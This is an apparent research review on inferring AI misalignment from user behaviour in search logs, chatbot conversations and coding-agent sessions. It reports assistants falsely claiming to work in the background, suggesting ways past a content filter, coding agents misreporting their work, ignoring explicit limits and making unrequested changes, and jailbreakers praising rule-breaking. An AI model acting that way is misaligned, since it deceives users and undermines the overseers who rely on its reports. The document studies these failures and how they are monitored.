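People often switch search engines for reasons other than dissatisfaction. Guo, White and colleagues (2011), in *Why Searchers Switch*, gave 216 Microsoft employees a browser add-on that asked for a reason whenever they changed search engine mid-session. Dissatisfaction explained only 26 per cent of the switches. Others were accidental, or were returns to the person's usual engine. Dissatisfaction explained 50 per cent of switches when people repeated the same query on the new engine, but 5 per cent when the two queries had no significant word in common. People dismissed the question in nearly half of all cases, and most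 often when the queries differed, so the 5 per cent figure is less reliable. Still, what someone does immediately after switching can be much more informative than the switch itself.

Williams and colleagues looked for further clues in what people do before they leave. They had 60 participants carry out tasks with short answers on a phone, such as converting a measurement or finding a celebrity's hair colour, and rate their satisfaction after each one. The phone recorded swipes and what was visible on the screen. From this the researchers estimated how long each person had spent reading an answer:

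reading time = Σ *t* × (visible area of the answer / visible area of the screen),

where *t* is how long each view lasted and the sum runs over all the views. An answer that fills half the screen for six seconds and a quarter of it for four gets 3 + 1, or 4 seconds.

More swiping was associated with lower satisfaction, and more reading time per pixel of the answer with higher satisfaction. Total time on the page had no significant relation to satisfaction. A classifier that combined these gestures with information about the queries separated good from bad abandonment with 75 per cent accuracy, a modest improvement on the 68 per cent it would have scored by calling every case bad. Participants had rated whole tasks, so the researchers counted only the last query of a satisfactory task as satisfying and every earlier one as a failure. This labelling favoured query information, because any query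 that a participant reformulated automatically counted as a failure.

Williams and colleagues could have reached 78 per cent by including facts about the page, such as whether it contained a weather answer, but they left these out because the search engine controls them. If weather answers predict satisfaction, a ranking system trained on the prediction may learn to show them everywhere. Swipes and reading are harder for a system to manipulate, although Williams and colleagues admit the difference is a matter of degree.

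### Talking to an assistant

A voice assistant often leaves no clicks to count. Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, had 60 people use Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, to control a phone, search the web and hold longer dialogues, such as planning a holiday. After each task, participants said how satisfied they were, whether they had completed it and whether it had taken a lot of effort. The correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were:

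| Type of task | Satisfaction and completion | Satisfaction and effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling the phone | 0.59 | −0.64 |
| Searching the web | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| Longer dialogues | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| All tasks | 0.18 | −0.75 |

Satisfaction with phone call tasks depended heavily on whether the call went through, while satisfaction with information searches depended mostly on how hard the person had to work. This may be partly because most people completed the search tasks, so completion varied too little to explain much of the difference in satisfaction. In the dialogues, the effort came from having to start again, for example when Cortana lost track of the fact that the conversation was about Chicago, and satisfaction fell sharply when this happened near the end. Repeated attempts are therefore a reasonable sign of frustration, but Cortana's trouble was with recognizing speech and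 keeping track of the conversation, which are capability failures rather than signs of a wrong objective.

Amazon has used customers' rephrased requests to improve its voice assistant, Alexa. When Alexa misunderstands, people tend to rephrase the request. By pooling these sequences across many customers, the system can learn which rewording usually works and substitute it the next time someone makes the failing request. This means people don't have to label the errors by hand. But the system has to distinguish customers who got what they wanted from customers who gave up, because both stop rephrasing.

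### Summaries that end the search

Search engines have since made good abandonment an explicit aim. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above the ordinary results. More than 2 billion people encounter them, according to company figures in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Google shows them by default, so seeing one doesn't indicate that a person wanted it.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On Google results pages with an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent on pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent for pages without one.

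Pew identified which searches produced summaries by rerunning them in April, so some people may have seen a different page. It also counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds, but that person could have been satisfied, given up or been answering a text message. PPC Land's *google disputes pew study showing ai overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reported that Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

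Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, and such searches may lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the Pew data with controls for the form of the query and each person's habits, and the differences remained. Their estimates imply that the odds of ending the session after a plain keyword search are about 1.6 times as high when a summary appears, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as high after a question. The researchers make no causal claim. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users in which Agarwal and Sen found that the summaries substantially reduced clicks to other sites and increased searches with no click.

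The old signals have also become harder to interpret. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, note that 30 seconds on a clicked page used to suggest that the search had gone well. When the clicked result sits below an AI summary, the same 30 seconds may mean that the summary left something out, or that it interested the person enough to read on. They collected satisfaction ratings for 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users and trained a language model to interpret each action in light of the query, the summary and the text of the page. The model predicted the ratings better than the existing methods they tested, but it was still trained to match users' ratings.

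Neither avoidance nor a rating can reveal an error that the user hasn't noticed. A rating can also be low when the answer is right, as when someone learns that her flight has been cancelled. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues (2025) of Google's results on baby care and pregnancy, which found that AI Overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. A parent who believes a wrong summary about a baby's medicine has no reason to click, rephrase the question or give a low rating, so both the log and the questionnaire would record her as satisfied.

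## Chatbot logs: what users' reactions show and miss

Users who dislike a chatbot's answer can say so in their next message. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, made the most direct attempt to use such messages as evidence of misalignment. The study used OpenAI's reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for those in which the user's mood got worse, and then to check whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

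In one case, the assistant promised to do a job in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours, increasingly frustrated, and finally got it to admit that it couldn't work in the background. The judge treated the episode as a breach of the rule against lying. In another case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't specify whether to remove certain cells or entire rows. The assistant chose entire rows without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user replied that the macro had deleted everything. Sheahan points out that this mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's reply.

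A third user was trying to get past a content filter that the assistant didn't control. The assistant guaranteed that its prompts would get through, but they didn't. The user's frustration alerted the judge, which faulted the assistant for promising something it couldn't know and for suggesting ways around the policy. The assistant was at fault, but the user was annoyed because the evasion had failed, and would have been happier with an assistant that was better at beating the filter.

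The link between mood and fault can also be accidental. One user asked for help rewriting a message begging someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation because the message was full of distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch and classifies the case as human misuse rather than AI misbehaviour.

Most of these cases don't show whether the assistant had a wrong objective. An assistant that invents progress may have learned to sound helpful, or it may have lacked accurate information about what it could do. In a milder but more suggestive case, the assistant ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, for eight turns in a row, instead of taking the obvious next step, until the user said no. One would expect this if training had rewarded long conversations, but the judges read only the text and could not check how the model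 was trained.

### What "twice as likely" amounts to

Sheahan doesn't report how many conversations soured or how many contained violations, and the signal's usefulness depends on both. Suppose that 10 per cent of 100,000 conversations sour, and that violations occur in 4 per cent of the soured conversations and 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
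| Soured | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Did not sour | 1,800 | 88,200 | 90,000 |
| All | 2,200 | 97,800 | 100,000 |

A reviewer who read every soured conversation would find violations in 4 per cent of them, compared with 2.2 per cent of all conversations. She would catch 400 of the 2,200 violations, or about 18 per cent. The other 1,800 would be in conversations where the user's mood never got worse.

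The share of violations caught doesn't depend on how common violations are. If a fraction *s* of conversations sour, and violations are twice as likely in those, the share caught is

2*s* / (1 + *s*).

This method would catch half of the violations only if at least a third of all conversations soured. The share of flags that are false alarms depends on how common violations are. If violations occurred in 40 per cent of soured conversations and 20 per cent of the others, only 60 per cent of the flags would be false alarms.

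Souring is still a useful way to choose which conversations to read. In the example, 10,000 soured conversations contain 400 violations, while 10,000 picked at random would contain about 220. AI judges can do much of the reading, and Sheahan found that more capable judges agreed better with human experts about which problems were real and how severe. But the test set contained a higher proportion of problem conversations than real traffic does, so in real use a larger share of the judges' reports would be false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly reports 5 per cent of clean conversations. Among the 10,000 soured conversations, it would make 360 correct reports and 480 false ones.

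The ratio of two may also overstate the connection. A longer conversation gives the user more time to get annoyed and the assistant more chances to break a rule, and Sheahan reports no adjustment for length. The judges could also read the user's complaints while looking for violations, much as the judges in the search study could see the second query. A complaint may lead a judge to a fault it would have missed in a calmer conversation, which helps with finding faults but makes the comparison between soured and calm conversations less fair.

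### Failures that nobody mentions

Outside researchers can't easily repeat this work. OpenAI acknowledges in another post on its alignment blog that real conversations are private and outside evaluators generally can't see them. Many researchers instead use WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats.

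Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had AI annotators examine 100,000 English WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The annotators tagged 63 per cent of them as failures. Of these, 79 per cent were invisible, 12 per cent were visible, and 9 per cent were mixed, meaning that the user reacted to some problems and missed others. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for complaints and corrections would catch only 12 per cent of failures. But it should also catch something in the mixed conversations, which would bring the total to 21 per cent.

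Three patterns were the most common. In a "confidence trap", the assistant confidently states something false and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and neither party notices. In a "walkaway", the conversation ends unresolved and the user never says it failed.

The 79 per cent figure depends heavily on short conversations. In 63 per cent of the sample, the user sent only one message. Failures in those conversations are almost bound to be invisible, because the user wrote nothing after the reply that could have contained an objection. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50 per cent of failures were invisible. That is a better estimate of how often people fail to object when they are still talking to the assistant.

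ChatGPT has improved since 2024, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the one-message conversations and had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the final annotator, so it graded its own answers along with the others, but favouritism alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Potts and Sudhof add that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This is weak evidence, because no user saw the new answers or could have complained about them.

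### Counting silent exits as failures

The walkaway was the most common pattern. Potts and Sudhof treat the user's silence here as a signal. They told the annotators to look for conversations that end without a natural closing, on an answer that doesn't fully meet the user's need. Good abandonment can fit that description too, for example when someone takes a decent draft of a cover letter and finishes it in her word processor.

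*TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faults in AI agents, gives silent exits even more weight. Its detector counts an abrupt end to a session as explicit dissatisfaction and gives it the full weight of 1.0, the same as a thumbs-down. Implicit signs such as rephrasing get 0.8 at most, although rephrasing was the better sign of dissatisfaction in the search studies.

What users do next can sometimes explain why they left a chat. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied people who appear more than once in WildChat and found that 10.7 per cent of sessions began with the user correcting or rephrasing an instruction from a session within the previous 30 minutes. The earlier sessions probably ended in failure. The method doesn't cover people who took the question to a search engine or a colleague, or who got what they wanted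 and closed the window.

The two annotators, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had trouble recognising walkaways when they read the raw conversations. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.16. Potts and Sudhof then had three models tag each conversation for 63 simpler signals, such as whether the user expressed frustration. When the annotators worked from a short report of these tags, without the conversation, kappa rose to 0.81.

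This improvement is only partly reassuring, because both annotators were now working from the same report and may have agreed because they applied similar rules to the same tags. Agreement on some tags was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.47 for whether the assistant had addressed what the user wanted. Potts and Sudhof reply that a person would often need to do research, with help from an AI, to judge a single conversation properly, which is a fair defence of using AI annotators. But nobody asked the users whether they had got what they wanted, so the 63 per cent failure rate is an estimate of how often an AI annotator would find fault.

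### Skilled users complain more

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked at how failures vary with the user's skill. They drew about 27,000 conversations from a larger version of WildChat that runs to 2025, and an AI annotator rated how skilfully the user handled the assistant in each one. The annotations imply the following rates:

| Rated skill | Failures per 100 conversations | Visible | Invisible |
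| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | 64 | 38 | 14 |
| Lowest | 24 | 3 | 21 |

The most skilled users had 2.7 times as many failures as the least skilled, but 13 times as many visible ones. Beginners had more of the failures that nobody mentioned, so a developer who relied on complaints would mistakenly think that the assistant served beginners well and skilled users badly.

Skilled users failed more often partly because they attempted more complex tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users. When Potts and Sudhof controlled for complexity, conversation length and subject, greater skill was associated with both more success and more visible failures. So an assistant's complaint rate can rise when its users become more experienced or give it harder work, even if its answers are no worse.

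The measure of skill is circular, though, because the annotator rated users by what they did in the conversation. Refining a request over several messages counted as skilful, and passively accepting an answer counted against the user. Pushing back therefore raises a user's skill rating and also makes a failure in the conversation visible. The statistical controls can't remove this overlap, so researchers would need to measure skill separately, for example by testing people before they use the assistant.

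Some of the conversations in the log may not have come from ordinary users. Potts and Sudhof excluded 1,654 that came from a group chat for the game Blockman Go, where someone had apparently connected the free service to an automated agent. They estimate that the full collection contains more than 200,000 such conversations. When one of these ends abruptly, that is not evidence that a person was dissatisfied.

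### Reading dissatisfaction from the next message

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which users themselves had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. It contained 107 English dialogues with 824 user messages, 17.8 per cent of which came straight after a marked reply. The researchers tested whether a model could identify those messages.

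Each method's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a bad reply, averaged over settings from catching a few such messages to catching them all. Flagging messages at random would score 17.8 per cent, and a perfect detector would score 100. The best methods scored about 33. GPT-5.1 scored 26 when it read only the user's message and 20 when it also read the reply the user was reacting to. A small trained model did almost as well from the assistant's reply alone (32.0) as from the user's reaction to it (33.1), so for that model the reaction added very little.

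The task is hard because whether users push back doesn't reliably show whether they are dissatisfied. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and then wrote "5 more". This looks like a request from a satisfied user, but the user had marked the reply as dissatisfying. A Japanese user told the assistant that it had the wrong television programme, but had not marked the reply as dissatisfying.

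Language may matter too. In English, some methods improved much more when they could compare the user's message with her previous one, because dissatisfied users sometimes changed their style. Saito and colleagues saw no clear advantage in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, but they had only 6 to 26 dialogues in each, so the difference could be chance. Still, a developer who has tested a detector only in English has little reason to trust it in other languages.

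Even a perfect detector of dissatisfaction would raise some false alarms, because good behaviour sometimes dissatisfies users. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses. Some responses were correct, some were false and, for most participants, some were refusals. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Explaining the refusal helped when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

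The researchers chose the questions, so participants had little at stake. Someone asking about her own medicine might prefer a refusal to a guess. But if the result holds in ordinary use, a developer who judged assistants by user satisfaction would rate one that admits ignorance below one that makes things up.

### Types of negative feedback

Researchers who study pushback mostly use a scheme from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), which sorts user feedback into four negative types and one positive. Don-Yehiya et al. applied it by hand to 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of chats with 25 models, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the conversations.

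| Type | Example | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Negative feedback was ten times as common as praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find this unsurprising, since users may get a better answer by correcting the assistant but not by thanking it. So a log with far more complaints than compliments doesn't show that most users are unhappy.

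An earlier scheme had another type, in which the user ignores an error and carries on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out because finding it requires someone to mark the errors first. They cite a 2019 chatbot dataset in which people had marked them. A sample of 100 conversations contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback, so users did not comment on most of the errors.

Researchers interpret requests for more in opposite ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat asking for something the answer should have included as mildly negative, while Shaikh and colleagues treat "Can you make it longer?" as a follow-up that shows the conversation is going well. Yet one user in the data from Saito and colleagues wrote only "SHORTER" after a reply she had marked as dissatisfying. People often work out what they want by looking at a draft, so the message alone may not show whether the draft was bad.

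*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* applied the scheme from Don-Yehiya and colleagues to every user message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations. From the fifth message onward, 85 of 86 messages counted as feedback. If nearly every late message is feedback, we can infer little from its presence except that the conversation was long.

Corrections and restatements also come in runs. Shaikh and colleagues calculated that a user message had a 12 per cent chance of correcting or restating something, but a 30 per cent chance after another message of that kind. One misunderstanding can thus produce several corrections, so a developer who counts messages will overstate the number of separate problems and should count conversations instead.

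Open frustration better predicts that a user will leave. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that frustrated messages from undergraduates were among the strongest signs that a student would stop using ChatGPT. But a frustrated student isn't necessarily right. One wrote, "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong".

The reasons users complain give a rough idea of how often a wrong objective could be responsible. *WildFeedback* (2024) found that factual errors were a frequent reason for dissatisfaction in chatbot conversations, while style accounted for 7 per cent and unrealistic expectations for 5 per cent. Factual errors are usually capability failures, although a model can also learn to state guesses as facts if training rewards confidence. Refusals seem to explain few complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that they made up less than 3 per cent of replies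 and were about equally common among replies that drew complaints and those that didn't.

### Whether the feedback is right

The same study is the main source of doubt about the quality of users' reactions. Praise was the most obvious problem. In both logs, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were also of lower quality. Many came from people trying to jailbreak the model, or talk it into breaking its rules, who praised it when it complied so that it would continue. Training a model to earn praise would therefore partly reward it for breaking its rules.

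Negative feedback was only slightly more useful. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model, trained to score answers as people would, then compared the two. On LMSYS, the version written with the complaint won 19 per cent of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48 per cent when it was also given the complaint. Small models trained on the versions written with the complaint usually did better on a benchmark of short questions, and worse on one of longer, harder questions, than models trained on the versions written without it. The researchers concluded that the feedback was too noisy to improve models reliably.

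Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judge instead. They took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model plant an error in each, in four different ways. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without simulated feedback explaining what to fix. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

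A judge model first checked whether each new answer had dealt with the complaint. A judge then compared the two versions without seeing the complaint. The table's last column covers only the cases where the version written with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't.

| Data | Model improving the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
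| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback increased the number of fixes every time, but the judge often failed to choose the fixed answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model which can't find an error on its own also can't recognise the correction. They tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's answers. Gemini chose the fixed answer 88 per cent of the time when it could repair the same error without help, and 72 per cent of the time when it needed the feedback. The judges also seemed to favour changes in style over substance.

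If this is correct, a developer who uses AI judges to decide which complaints deserve attention will tend to dismiss the ones that contain new information. The criticism applies well to the 19 per cent result, where the reward model wasn't given the user's complaint, but less well to the 48 per cent result, where it was given the complaint and still showed no preference for the answer that took it into account.

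The two studies also tested different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9 per cent of feedback that a model classified as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, for example, they discarded the complaint. The earlier study had no such filter, so much of what looked like noise in it may have been personal preferences, which are useful for helping the person who holds them but misleading as a guide to what others want.

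In real conversations, an answer counts as "fixed" if it addresses the user's complaint. An answer that gives in to a mistaken user would pass this test, and a judge would be right to prefer the other answer. The planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers knew that each complaint was true, but this also means that the planted errors can't show how often real complaints are true. Human annotators often disagreed with the automatic verdicts on real data, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The planted errors were also factual and logical mistakes, so they show that pushback can reveal capability failures, but not whether it can reveal a wrong objective.

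Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the answers, but found this too difficult because the material was long and covered a wide range of technical subjects. To find out how often users' complaints are justified, researchers would need specialists in each subject to check the original answers before seeing the users' reactions.

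## Coding agents: interruptions, rejected work and discarded code

A chat log usually ends when the user starts using the answer, so the developer can't see how much of the answer the user keeps. Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands in a software project, leave a fuller record. Their logs can show that a programmer stopped the agent partway through a task, said it had changed the wrong file, or made it undo the change. Programmers also save their work in commits, which are dated snapshots of the project, so researchers can check which of the agent's lines the programmers kept.

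*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The programmers had opted in by installing a tool that stores each session alongside the commits it led to. To trace the agent's code, the researchers replayed its edits in order, tagged each line it added, and looked for those lines in the committed version.

Users interrupted the agents in 4.5 per cent of turns and, in 45.7 per cent, pushed back after the agent had finished. Only 59.4 per cent of the lines the agents wrote ended up in a commit. Yet an AI judge gave 87.5 per cent of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, and two people who rated a sample of 100 sessions gave similar scores.

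### Correction as ordinary steering

These figures are compatible because much of the pushback was ordinary steering. The researchers' "correction" category includes changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead". They also told the AI classifier to lean toward pushback when it was unsure about a message containing words like "undo" or "wrong". The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who kept the same goal throughout and gave precise instructions for reaching it. Pushback was especially common in work on user interfaces, at 74 per cent of prompts, where a programmer may need to see a page before she knows where she wants the button.

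A stricter count found far fewer problems. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for episodes in which an agent departed from what the programmer had asked for or meant, and the programmer objected. They found about 5 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, the kind that SWE-chat collects. One episode can include several objections, and the search gave up some coverage for accuracy, but these two differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 5 and 46.

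Discarded code is also hard to interpret. Programmers deleted about 30 per cent of the agents' lines, and the agents overwrote roughly another 8 per cent, typically after pushback. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form. The programmers had thrown that code away, but it could have been a mistake, a temporary test or one of three versions they wanted to compare.

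### Code that users keep

In 41 per cent of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, a practice known as "vibe coding". Users kept more of the agent's work in these sessions than in others. To see whether the code was safe, the researchers ran Semgrep, which scans for known risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit.

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's lines kept | New security flaws per 1,000 lines |
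| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmer only | – | 0.12 |
| Programmer and agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent almost entirely | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. A developer who measured quality by the share of code kept would therefore prefer vibe-coded sessions, even though they produced the least secure code. Baumann and colleagues say that users may have kept a higher share of the code in these sessions because the agent did better work or because they checked it less. The flaws make the second explanation more plausible, because users who don't read the code can't reject it for its flaws.

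These users still pushed back about as often as everyone else. They may have been reacting to how the program behaved when they ran it, which often doesn't reveal a security flaw. The ratio of 3.8 is only a rough estimate of the harm done by agents, because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project, and a single Semgrep rule, about how projects refer to outside build tools, produced a third of the findings.

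### Sessions missing from the record

If a programmer gives up and throws away everything the agent did, the session never enters SWE-chat, because the tool stores sessions only when there is a commit. This creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much it could matter. If a fraction *a* of all sessions went unrecorded and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be

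(1 − *a*) × 73.2,

where 73.2 is the average for the recorded sessions. With 10 per cent missing, the average falls to 65.9. With 20 per cent it falls to 58.6, and with 30 per cent to 51.2. Nobody knows the real value of *a*. A score of zero may also be too harsh, since some people who discard everything have learned that an idea won't work, and that may have been all they wanted to know.

Survivorship bias can make a deteriorating agent appear to improve. Suppose that 80 of 100 sessions deserve a score of 80 and the other 20 deserve 40, for an average of 72. An update then makes the 20 bad sessions deserve 0, and programmers abandon them before they are scored. The recorded average rises to 80, while the average over all 100 sessions falls to 64.

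A collection that omits abandoned sessions probably underrepresents beginners. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, including sessions that produced nothing. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 19 per cent of those by apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. This comparison is somewhat circular, like the skill ratings in the chat logs, because an AI classifier inferred expertise from the session itself, partly from who corrected whom. Anthropic also couldn't see whether people later used or discarded the code.

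### Experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with about 10 Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. One might expect the rate to fall with experience, since users learn how to instruct the agent and the most dissatisfied ones leave. Experienced users also let the agent work without asking permission more often. Those with 750 sessions approved all actions automatically in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 per cent for newer users.

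Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Alternatively, people who interrupt a lot may be more likely to keep using the product. Either way, interruptions can become more frequent without the agent getting worse, as complaints can in chat.

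Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

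The last three reasons, which account for 19 per cent of the interruptions, need not involve any fault in the agent. Interrupting because the agent has already helped enough is the coding equivalent of good abandonment. The largest category includes both users who forgot to mention something and users whose agent ignored what they had said.

The timing of an interruption can narrow down the reasons for it. In SWE-chat, 14.7 per cent of interruptions came directly after the agent presented a finished plan, although presenting plans made up only 0.1 per cent of its actions. These users apparently read the plan and changed course before the agent edited any code. That is much weaker evidence against the agent than an interruption just after it has deleted a file it was told to keep.

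### What programmers object to

Tang and colleagues used an AI judge to classify 16,118 episodes of pushback by what had gone wrong. An episode could fall into more than one category.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
| --- | --- |
| The agent broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% |
| It misread what the programmer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
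| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| It went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| It ran a malformed command or made a similar slip | 2.9% |

They call all of these misalignment, but faulty code, wrong diagnoses and malformed commands are usually capability failures on the narrower definition. A vague request often causes misreading, as it did in 44 per cent of those episodes. Unrequested work is harder to classify. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it. Training that rewards finished changes could produce this habit, but so could misunderstanding the question. Of the episodes of unrequested work, 39 per cent also involved a misreading.

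Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of them, while violated instructions and misreported work made up a growing share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that works and answers that seem complete, while obedience to a programmer's limits and honest reporting are harder to measure. This would fit the prediction that a more capable model trained toward the same faulty target makes fewer errors from lack of skill but still makes the errors that come from the target. But the mix of models, users and tasks also changed over the period, and because the total fell, a growing share doesn't mean that misreporting became more common.

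Data from Meta point the other way. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, studied sessions that the company's engineers had marked with a "dislike", drew up a list of common faults, and had AI classifiers look for them in 42,920 ordinary sessions. About 29 per cent contained at least one. The researchers also compared two of Anthropic's models:

| Fault | All sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
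| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made unrequested changes | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Kept failing to use a tool correctly | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Opus ignored instructions and made unrequested changes less often than Sonnet, but got stuck in loops more often. An agent can ignore an instruction because it has the wrong objective or, more simply, because it loses track of the instruction, which is a failure of skill. These differences therefore don't establish that Opus has better objectives but weaker skills. Engineers may also have given the two models different work.

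The Wink system monitors the agent and inserts a reminder, invisible to the user, when it detects one of these faults. In a 15-day experiment, engineers intervened 4.2 per cent less often per session in the half of the traffic with Wink than in the half without it. The rate of failed tool calls also fell, from 5.29 to 5.07 per cent. Tool failures don't depend on what users notice or how patient they are, so the reminders seem to have reduced actual faults as well as users' reactions to them.

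When an agent had strayed from its instructions and received a single reminder, it began following them again 88 per cent of the time, according to an AI judge. The agents that recovered were evidently able to follow the instruction. They may have lost track of it in a long session, or training may have given it too little weight, but the recovery rate doesn't show which. Nanda and colleagues also note that a justified reminder sometimes made the agent stop and ask the engineer a question, which adds a user turn. A company that treated every extra turn as a failure would discourage its agent from asking.

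A different experiment tested whether programmers' objections are useful guides to what they want. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents and a simulated user based on the original one. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, such as committing a change too early, and another to avoid them. They scored each replay as

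share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1),

counting only messages after the opening request, so an agent scored higher if it needed less steering. The agent that avoided the actions did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. With ties counted as half, it won 66.3 per cent of the time.

So the objections probably contained information about the users' goals. But the test is partly circular, because the researchers built the simulated user from a record that included those objections. Kim and colleagues also assume that users accepted whatever they didn't object to, which would count an unnoticed security flaw as approved work. An agent that knows in advance what will annoy someone should do better whether the original mistake came from a wrong aim or a lack of skill.

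### Overstated success

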